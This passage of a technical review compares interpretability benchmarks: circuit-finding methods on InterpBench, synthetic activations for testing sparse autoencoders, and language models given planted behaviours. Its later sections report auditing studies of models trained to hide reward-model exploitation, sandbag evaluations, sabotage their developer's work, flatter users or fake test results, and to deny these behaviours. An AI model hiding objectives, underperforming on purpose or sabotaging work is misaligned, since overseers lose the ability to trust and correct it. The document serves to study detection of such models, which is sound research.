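IIT itself doesn't require localized circuits, since a researcher could assign one variable to many components or to a direction that runs across several neurons. Gupta and colleagues propose training models at the level of subspaces, which would allow tests of DAS and SAEs. The current models have too few features for SAEs.

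### Five ways to search for a circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with two versions of subnetwork probing and two of edge attribution patching.

Subnetwork probing gives each component a mask, which determines whether the component stays in the circuit. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

error on the task + *λ* × (size of the circuit)

so a larger *λ* produces a smaller circuit. The edge version has a mask for every connection. In the node version, Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as part of the circuit if the components at both ends were.

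Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what would happen if a connection carried its value from another input. Let *m*(*b*) and *m*(*s*) be what the connection carries on the base and source inputs, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input, measured on *b*. Then

score = (*m*(*s*) − *m*(*b*)) · *g*

The score is the size of the change multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to small changes. One backward pass gives *g* for the whole network, which makes EAP fast. But it assumes the loss changes at the same rate all the way from *m*(*b*) to *m*(*s*).

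Suppose the loss is ReLU(1 − *m*), and *m* falls from 2 on the base input to 0 on the source input. The loss rises from 0 to 1, so the connection matters. But the gradient of the loss is zero at *m* = 2, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The gradient is 0 over the first half of this path and −1 over the second half, so the average is −0.5. Multiplying it by the change of −2 in *m* gives 1, the actual rise in the loss.

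The table gives the 2024 results comparing each method with ACDC on the 16 main models, and the results of a 2026 rerun by Tan and colleagues. The effect size is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's on another randomly chosen task, so 0.5 means no difference. Precision is the proportion of selected connections that are correct when the selected circuit is limited to the size of the true one.

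| Method | p-value against ACDC, 2024 | Effect size, 2024 | Median AUROC, 2026 | Median precision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 | 0.975 | 0.583 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 | 0.855 | 0.500 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.500 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.600 |

In Gupta and colleagues' 2024 tests, ACDC clearly beat the node version of subnetwork probing. Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests, which included two compiled programs and some hand-found circuits, had shown a less clear difference between the two methods. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, though 16 tasks are too few to show that the two are equal. The edge version of subnetwork probing was significantly worse than ACDC, though the margin was tiny. Plain EAP did badly. ACDC had one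 poor result, on a task of classifying each word's length as odd or even, where every method except EAP beat it. Gupta and colleagues did not investigate why.

All these scores treat an attention head as one unit. The five methods can distinguish a head's queries, keys and values, but SIIT doesn't control which of those the model uses, so Gupta and colleagues counted a head as found if a method selected any of the three.

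### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, and suggest that this hurt EAP and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients. They think the gradients may be small because training continued until both intervention accuracies reached 100 per cent. By then the loss may be nearly flat around each input, as in the ReLU example. The good results for EAP-IG fit this explanation, because EAP-IG also measures gradients away from the flat region.

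The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, EAP would rank the connections in the same order and its AUROC would not change. The explanation therefore requires that the gradients of important connections shrank more than those of unimportant ones, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

If EAP failed because SIIT flattens the loss, the case for the benchmark would also be weaker. InterpBench describes its benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these models will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. But EAP could do better on a language model whose training did not flatten the loss, and a poor score on InterpBench would then reflect how its models were trained. Mueller and colleagues note that InterpBench's tasks are relatively simple because people designed the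 circuits, so a good score is limited evidence too.

### Later results on the same benchmark

In the rerun by Tan and colleagues, EAP's median AUROC was close to ACDC's, and both versions of subnetwork probing were well behind. Their test set had 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, chosen so that no two were closely related. They don't explain why EAP did so much better than in 2024. EAP may fail badly on a few models and do well on the rest, because its mean AUROC was only 0.896, compared with a median of 0.960. Geng and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On eight of their ten InterpBench models, EAP's circuits matched at least 95 per cent of the full model's answers, but on the other two they matched only 59 and 26 per cent. EAP-IG's circuits matched more than 99 per cent on all ten.

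The ranking also depends on how one calculates AUROC. ACDC comes first in the table, which uses every threshold that each method provides, but EAP-IG came first when Tan and colleagues compared circuits at ten fixed sizes. A method can have a high AUROC and still make many mistakes, because only 5.7 per cent of the connections in the median model belong to the circuit. With circuits no larger than the true one, ACDC found 56 per cent of the correct connections in the median model.

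Some of these errors may come from the ground-truth circuits. SIIT swaps whole components, so it controls the individual connections only indirectly. When Geng and colleagues converted the known circuits for their own tests, they found that copying only the listed connections could leave out contributions that the model needs, so they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit.

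Tan and colleagues also introduced Graph Circuit Learning, which trains a neural network on the known circuits of 25 models and then predicts the circuits of others. With the ten fixed sizes, its median AUROC was 0.946, but its circuits preserved the models' behaviour less well than ACDC's, with an average faithfulness of 0.82 against 0.96. The method could easily learn patterns specific to the Tracr compiler, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

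A method that makes no interventions gave a more surprising result. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of InterpBench models and used sparse linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones. They added a connection to the circuit wherever the regression kept a link. On the 16 main models and the name-completion model, their circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 connections, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. The regression had the same error as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 main models. For all three methods, most errors were missed connections.

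Activity alone was a poor guide to how the simulated microprocessor worked, but SIIT probably removes much of that problem. According to Gupta and colleagues, the strictness loss makes unassigned components roughly constant on the task's inputs, and a regression will ignore a component that doesn't vary. In a language model, by contrast, components vary for many reasons besides the task a researcher is studying. Yin and colleagues found their method useful on SAE features in language models, but those models have no known circuit to check the results against.

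### Circuits that share an MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, tried to make SIIT models less tidy by training several circuits into one transformer. They designed circuits for four tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. Each input starts with a symbol that identifies the task, and one attention head is meant to read it. The circuits use separate attention heads but share the same MLPs. They hoped that this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, without their having to specify what each neuron did.

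They also found a possible weakness in the original SIIT, which swaps only one unassigned component at a time. Suppose two unassigned heads both learn to do the same job as the assigned head. When training swaps one of them, the other still has the right value, and a later MLP could compare the heads and ignore the one that disagrees. Each unassigned head would then appear to have no effect even though the model was using both, so the same redundancy problem would make the ground truth itself wrong.

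Anders and Garriga-Alonso had no direct evidence that this happens, and the interchange loss already rules out the simplest version, in which two idle heads together override the assigned head. Swapping the assigned head would then not change the answer, which the loss would penalise, so any backup would have to be subtler. Still, accuracy dropped when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned components at once, as it would if there were hidden backups.

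To prevent backups, Anders and Garriga-Alonso include each unassigned component in a swap with 50 per cent probability, so training covers many combinations of idle components. They also sum the three losses and update the weights once per batch. The original method updated the weights three times, once for each loss, which they thought might pull the network towards three different solutions. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models, but the 16 models in their comparison of methods came from the original procedure.

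Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether the shared MLPs contained polysemantic neurons, or to train SAEs on those MLPs. Two circuits can pass through the same MLP but use separate neurons. Even if the neurons are polysemantic, the test would be much the same as before for a component-level method, because each step of each circuit is still assigned to a component.

They also foresaw a problem with using these models to judge SAEs. If an SAE failed to find the expected features, the SAE might be at fault, or SIIT might not have produced the intended mechanism. The answer key specifies what each component should do but not how it represents its variables, so it can't show which explanation is right.

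*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 language models of varying width and sparsity, trained on ordinary text with no planted circuit. It treats the compact circuits that reproduce the models' predictions as an "operational ground truth". The models learn their own mechanisms, but nobody knows these in advance, and training for sparsity may itself favour small, localized circuits.

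## Artificial activations with known overlapping features

InterpBench's transformers are unsuitable for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and researchers who develop SAEs often test them without a network. They pick a set of feature directions, add up random selections of them, and treat the sums as a layer's activations. Because they chose the directions, they can check whether an SAE finds them. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren et al., 2024) used 512 features in 256 dimensions, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

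### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. It takes in an activation vector *a* and outputs a reconstruction *â*:

*f* = *σ*(*E*(*a* − *b*) + *e*)

*â* = *Wf* + *b*

The encoder *E* produces one number for each latent, and the function *σ* sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder *W* has one column per latent. Each active latent adds its column to the output, multiplied by the latent's value. The vectors *b* and *e* are learned constants. Training minimises

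|*a* − *â*|² + *λ* × (penalty for active latents)

Some SAEs drop the penalty and directly limit how many latents can be active. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Ideally, each column of *W* ends up as the direction of one feature.

Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an SAE has all five directions exactly right, numbered in order around the pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Keeping only the largest correctly identifies feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. Latents 1 and 3 together reconstruct this activation perfectly, but so does latent 2 alone, and the sparsity penalty favours latent 2 alone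 because that uses fewer latents.

### Generating the activations

Every activation in SynthSAEBench is a weighted sum of the known directions plus a constant vector *β*:

*a* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*d*ₙ + *β*, with *n* = 16,384

The directions *d*ᵢ are random vectors of length 1, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap. The strengths *c*ᵢ are mostly zero, and a program draws them afresh for each activation:

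1. It draws a random number for each feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be. The most common features fire on up to 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest on 0.05 per cent.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent "dog" does, and at most one child of any parent can fire at a time. A child's strength also rises with its parent's.

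On average, 34 features are active at once. To measure superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, then average these values over all features. The result is about 0.15, compared with 0.81 for the pentagon. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Nobody knows how many features the model has, but the exact number matters little because the measure rises very slowly as features are added. It depends much more on the number of dimensions. Even ten trillion features would have an overlap below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions, so the benchmark probably has more superposition than larger language models do.

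### Scoring what an SAE recovers

The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance explained, which measures how well it reconstructs activations. SynthSAEBench adds two scores that need ground truth. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares directions. An algorithm pairs each decoder column *w*ⱼ with a different true direction *d*ᵢ so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then

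MCC = average of |*w*ⱼ · *d*ᵢ| over all pairs

with every vector scaled to length 1. The second score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It matches each latent to the feature whose direction is closest and calculates

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where precision *P* is the proportion of the latent's firings for which the feature was really active, and recall *R* is the proportion of the feature's firings that the latent detected. A latent with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.62. The benchmark averages this over all latents.

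The two scores can disagree. In the pentagon example, the SAE has an MCC of 1 because its directions are perfect, but latent 2 fires when it should not, which lowers its precision.

### Results by type of SAE

The table shows results from Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page for SAEs with an L0 of 25, averaged over five training runs.

| Type of SAE | How it limits active latents | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
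|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the input alone | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | Each latent has its own learned threshold | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the latents' values | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
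| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, even though they reconstructed activations worse than every type except the standard one. Their lead partly depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, they still had the highest F1 (0.860), but BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to latents that almost never fire, a problem for Matryoshka SAEs when L0 is low.

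Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. It has no separate encoder. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction best fits the remainder of the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats. In the pentagon example, it would pick latent 2 first, which would leave no remainder. To test whether overlap was responsible, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap, the other types explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its F1 and MCC fell, probably because when many features share few dimensions, some unrelated latent will usually fit the remainder, and Matching Pursuit will pick it.

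None of the five SAE types was close to perfect. Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are at fault, since the activations fit the SAEs' assumptions exactly.

That conclusion is fair for F1 but needs qualifying for MCC. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models presumably have too few latents as well. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing features. Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) mentions that a decoder of this size reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when given the true strengths. Much of the gap between 0.79 and 1 therefore comes from the SAEs' chosen size, although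 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see mixing as a flaw that better training should fix.

### Agreement with language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's case that these results transfer rests on five patterns that also appear in SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality scores despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- SAE latents are worse classifiers than logistic regression probes.
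- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

The evidence on Matching Pursuit comes from Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), which compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2b. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance at both levels of L0 but was worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can detect a concept. It also had more feature absorption, where a general latent such as "dog" stays off because a more specific one activates instead. Chanin calls the comparison "not a rigorous analysis".

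Five matches are more evidence than most testbeds have, but they are weaker than five successful predictions because researchers already knew the patterns. Chanin also says that the benchmark deliberately includes known difficulties for SAEs, such as hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs should do well on data made largely of trees, because their training encourages the earliest latents to represent general concepts. The ranking held when the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees changed, but the standard type had the best MCC when feature strengths varied a lot.

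*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on a different synthetic dataset, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and no hierarchy. Each SAE had 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. Matryoshka's advantage in SynthSAEBench disappeared here, although the two rankings don't directly conflict because SynthSAEBench's results don't include plain TopK. By the measure above, these features also overlap more than twice as much as those in SynthSAEBench, which may also matter.

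Attempts to improve SAEs on the benchmark are a harder test of transfer. Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments largely on its own, which raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Results on language models have been mixed so far. One of the main changes, an encoder that refines its answer over several steps, seemed to break on language models at one setting, and at gentler settings Chanin could not separate its effect from noise. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to this synthetic model.

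### Checking the scores that researchers use on language models

That noise comes from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. Its scores are proxies, since nobody knows the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used synthetic activations to check three of them:

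- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a concept using only the *k* most informative latents.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men. It then removes the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the *N* latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

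Chanin recreated these tests with SynthSAEBench features in place of human concepts and ran them on 35 SAEs. Chanin then compared each score's ranking of the SAEs with the rankings by MCC and F1. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Proxy score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, *k* = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
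| Sparse probing, single features, *k* = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, *k* = 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, *N* = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

(The combined features join a feature that the SAE should have learned with one that was probably too rare, for example "both are active".)

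Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well, but TPP at its usual setting of *N* = 10 does not track it at all. TPP correlated better with MCC (0.42) when Chanin tested it on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a sound score should show no relationship. Chanin suggests that TPP partly measures how an SAE mixes common features with rare ones.

SCR looks acceptable at *N* = 10, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin had built the perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true directions and the true strengths. Across variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2b, SCR at *N* = 10 fell during training for two of four SAEs, and TPP fell for all four when *N* was 50 or more, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

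The fixed value of *N* may explain some of SCR's failures. In the perfect SAE, each feature has a single latent. Removing ten latents deletes the unwanted feature and several others, and removing 500 deletes about an eighth of the SAE, possibly including latents that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over many latents would lose less useful information. A large *N* would then favour SAEs that spread features this way, which fits the change of sign in the table.

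Sparse probing has limits too. With *k* = 16, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also ignores the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2b, which destroys its reconstructions, the score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. Korznikov and colleagues found that language model SAEs whose directions or firing patterns they had kept at or near random values still scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

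Using SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular, because the evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles language models comes partly from SAEBench scores. Much of that evidence uses sparse probing, the score that the audit supports, so the evidence and the audit are at least consistent. The audit did not cover some scores, including one that measures how well a language model can describe a latent in words, which is impossible for synthetic features because they have no meaning.

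### Fixed directions that nothing uses

These activations involve no training, and their features are as artificial as the variables in a compiled program, but they do not favour neuron-level methods. A typical activation has a length of 28, so each of its 768 coordinates is typically about 1 in size. A feature of strength 4.5 contributes only about 0.16 to a typical coordinate, and dozens of other active features contribute similar amounts. Reading or ablating one coordinate therefore reveals almost nothing about any feature, while a probe that combines all 768 can detect the feature reliably.

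The benchmark rests on different assumptions. No later layers process the activations, so there is no output to change, no circuit to find, and no distinction between features a network uses and features that are merely present. As a result, ACDC and distributed alignment search cannot run on it, and redundancy cannot arise.

Every feature is also a fixed straight direction by construction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that language models represent some concepts as curved shapes instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week, colours and temperatures formed smooth curves or surfaces. Gradually moving an activation from the average position for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's predictions smoothly.

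Suppose the seven days lie on a circle. Since latents cannot be negative, an SAE could cover the plane of the circle with four latents, two for each axis, or give each day its own latent. Both reconstruct every day perfectly, and there is no single list of true directions for calculating an MCC. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial sums of known curved shapes in 128 dimensions. With about four latents active at a time, small groups of latents covered the shapes fairly well. When more were active, many redundant latents fired for each point. Their testbed has its own built-in assumption, that activations are sums of such shapes, and they don't claim that it holds for real networks.

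Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features may not be linear and hope to add curved ones. They defend the current benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when its central assumption holds exactly is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may not hold. This argument resembles Lindner and colleagues' minimum bar for compiled transformers, and it doesn't cover SAEs that pass.

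The argument holds only if the benchmark is easier than a language model in every way that matters. Straight directions make it easier, but heavy overlap may make it harder than a large model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know the right settings for overlap, correlation or hierarchy. The argument also applies only to methods that look for fixed directions. A method designed to find curves could do badly on SynthSAEBench and still work on a model that represents the days of the week as a circle.

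## Language models given a planted behaviour

The features in SynthSAEBench have no effect on anything, because no network uses them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known behaviour into a working language model and testing whether a method finds it. They usually finetune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and call the result a model organism. The ground truth is less detailed than for a planted circuit. Researchers know what the model learned, because they chose the training data, but gradient descent determined which weights changed. A method can therefore get a perfect score by identifying the behaviour without locating it in the model.

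The idea is older than large language models. Yang and Kim, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), added objects to pictures of scenes. They checked whether attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input matters, gave low scores to objects the network hardly needed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), trained models to rely on misleading signals such as a blurred background. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for. Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planted 12 trojans (hidden triggers that change a network's output) and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover them.

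### A blind auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden problem and another group tries to find out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models while hiding this, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and each of the 52 biases was something it scored too highly.

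Three of the four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that teams identified it by inspecting which SAE features were active. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the game with access to chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The interpretability tools and the search engine were crucial to winning. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

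These rates may be too optimistic, since Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents. Searching the training data doesn't involve examining the network. It finds the material used to plant the behaviour. If a flaw were accidental, an auditor might not recognise the training data behind it as relevant.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small sets of added weights that make a model report its own learned behaviours. In the open copy of the game's model, they revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the underlying aim of scoring well with reward models. The model had not been directly trained on one of the 16, which suggests that the behaviours have something in common. But the ground truth doesn't establish whether the model stores that common factor as a single variable, so it can't show whether a method that finds one is right.

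Later games have had very different results. In one from 2025, auditors had to find the two models in a group of five that deliberately underperformed on tests. They classified only one of the five correctly, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor who read transcripts collected by an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and the auditor used no interpretability tools.

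### AuditBench

One model with a planted behaviour is too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inserting fake test results into code for impossible problems. They planted each behaviour in some versions with example conversations and in others with invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then used one of two procedures to train each model not to admit its behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

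An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
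| None | No | 35.5% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these tools, something the agent rarely did by itself.

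The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and given the less effective training against confessing. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained with conversations, and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models given the more effective training. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into predicted words, gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better. They had already outperformed other interpretability methods on models that keep a secret in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

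A tool can be useful even if its average score is low. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with assisted text completion. In the model that faked test results, SAEs found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. The score therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it, so the SAEs' poor average is weak evidence against looking for directions.

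The winning tool may also have succeeded partly because of how the behaviour was planted. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easier document-trained models, but its gains on conversation-trained models were modest. Models that learned a behaviour from raw documents are likely to show it when they continue raw text. A testbed can therefore favour a method that matches the format of its models' training data, whether or not that method is localist.

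### Traces of narrow finetuning

The strongest evidence that planting makes a behaviour easy to find comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares a finetuned model with the original on text that has nothing to do with the finetuning. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and, for each of the first five tokens *j* (words or pieces of words), calculated

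*δ*ⱼ = average of [*h*(finetuned, *j*) − *h*(original, *j*)]

where *h* is the activation in the residual stream at the middle layer. If finetuning had changed the model only on relevant inputs, *δ* should contain little information. To interpret it, they translated *δ* into words and also steered the finetuned model by adding a multiple of *δ* to its activations as it wrote. One model had learned from risky financial advice. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

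The tests covered 33 models with planted behaviours, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six gave harmful advice, six concealed a word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to describe what each model had learned, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5.

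| Information available to the agent | Broad topic or better (grade 2+) | Specific details (grade 4+) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues could still read the traces when they compared the planted models with versions from before any chat training, although that difference also included everything the chat training had changed. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace of its own. A method that performs well on these planted models could therefore fail on a model whose behaviour came from broad training.

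Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. They tested this on three small models with a kind of interchange intervention, in which the replacement came from the original model and affected only one direction:

new activation = *P* *h*(original) + (1 − *P*) *h*(finetuned)

Here *P* keeps only the part of an activation that lies along *δ*. After the swap, all three models predicted their finetuning documents worse. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the bias towards the topic were overfitting. The third predicted it slightly worse, but swapping control directions had a similar effect on that model.

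The swap shows that the direction contributes to what the model learned, but not that it is the mechanism behind a particular false belief. Far more agents identified the topic than the details, which fits the idea that the direction mostly encodes the topic. Even so, a fixed direction present on almost any text is very convenient for direction-finding methods and helps neuron-level methods much less.

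### Mixing in unrelated data

If the traces come from training on a single topic, adding other topics should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one sample for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal numbers of samples and documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But in one Llama model, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the baseline, and the model also learned the false facts less well. Some of the drop may therefore have come from weakening the behaviour rather than disguising it better.

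Information about the finetuning also survived the mixing. Kocher and colleagues compared the scores that the two models give to each possible next word:

Δ(word) = score(finetuned) − score(original)

They counted how often each word's score was among those that had risen most on ordinary web text. At every mixing ratio up to two ordinary samples per finetuning document, this method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent write better descriptions. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs only the outputs of both models, so it makes no assumption about where a behaviour is stored.

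Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training does not reliably make models harder to interpret. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks each, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered accuracy in two cases, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Matching the strength of the behaviour may explain part of the disagreement with Minder and colleagues, whose mixed models sometimes learned less. The studies also used different training data and tools.

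### One behaviour, planted in several ways

Even with the strength matched, the training method strongly affected how easily tools could find a quirk, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another. Shuffling the training data changed the results far less, so chance probably doesn't explain these differences. The most realistic method put the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The resulting models were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering for essentially every quirk.

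Szablewski and colleagues suggest that tools may partly be detecting the unnatural style of planted data. Activation oracles identified a quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in models that learned it from another planted model's answers, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained directly.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 published models trained to follow a hidden yes-or-no rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a less damaging method, and the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Across 19 of the models with harmless quirks, the logit lens's performance correlated with the models' general knowledge at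 0.76.

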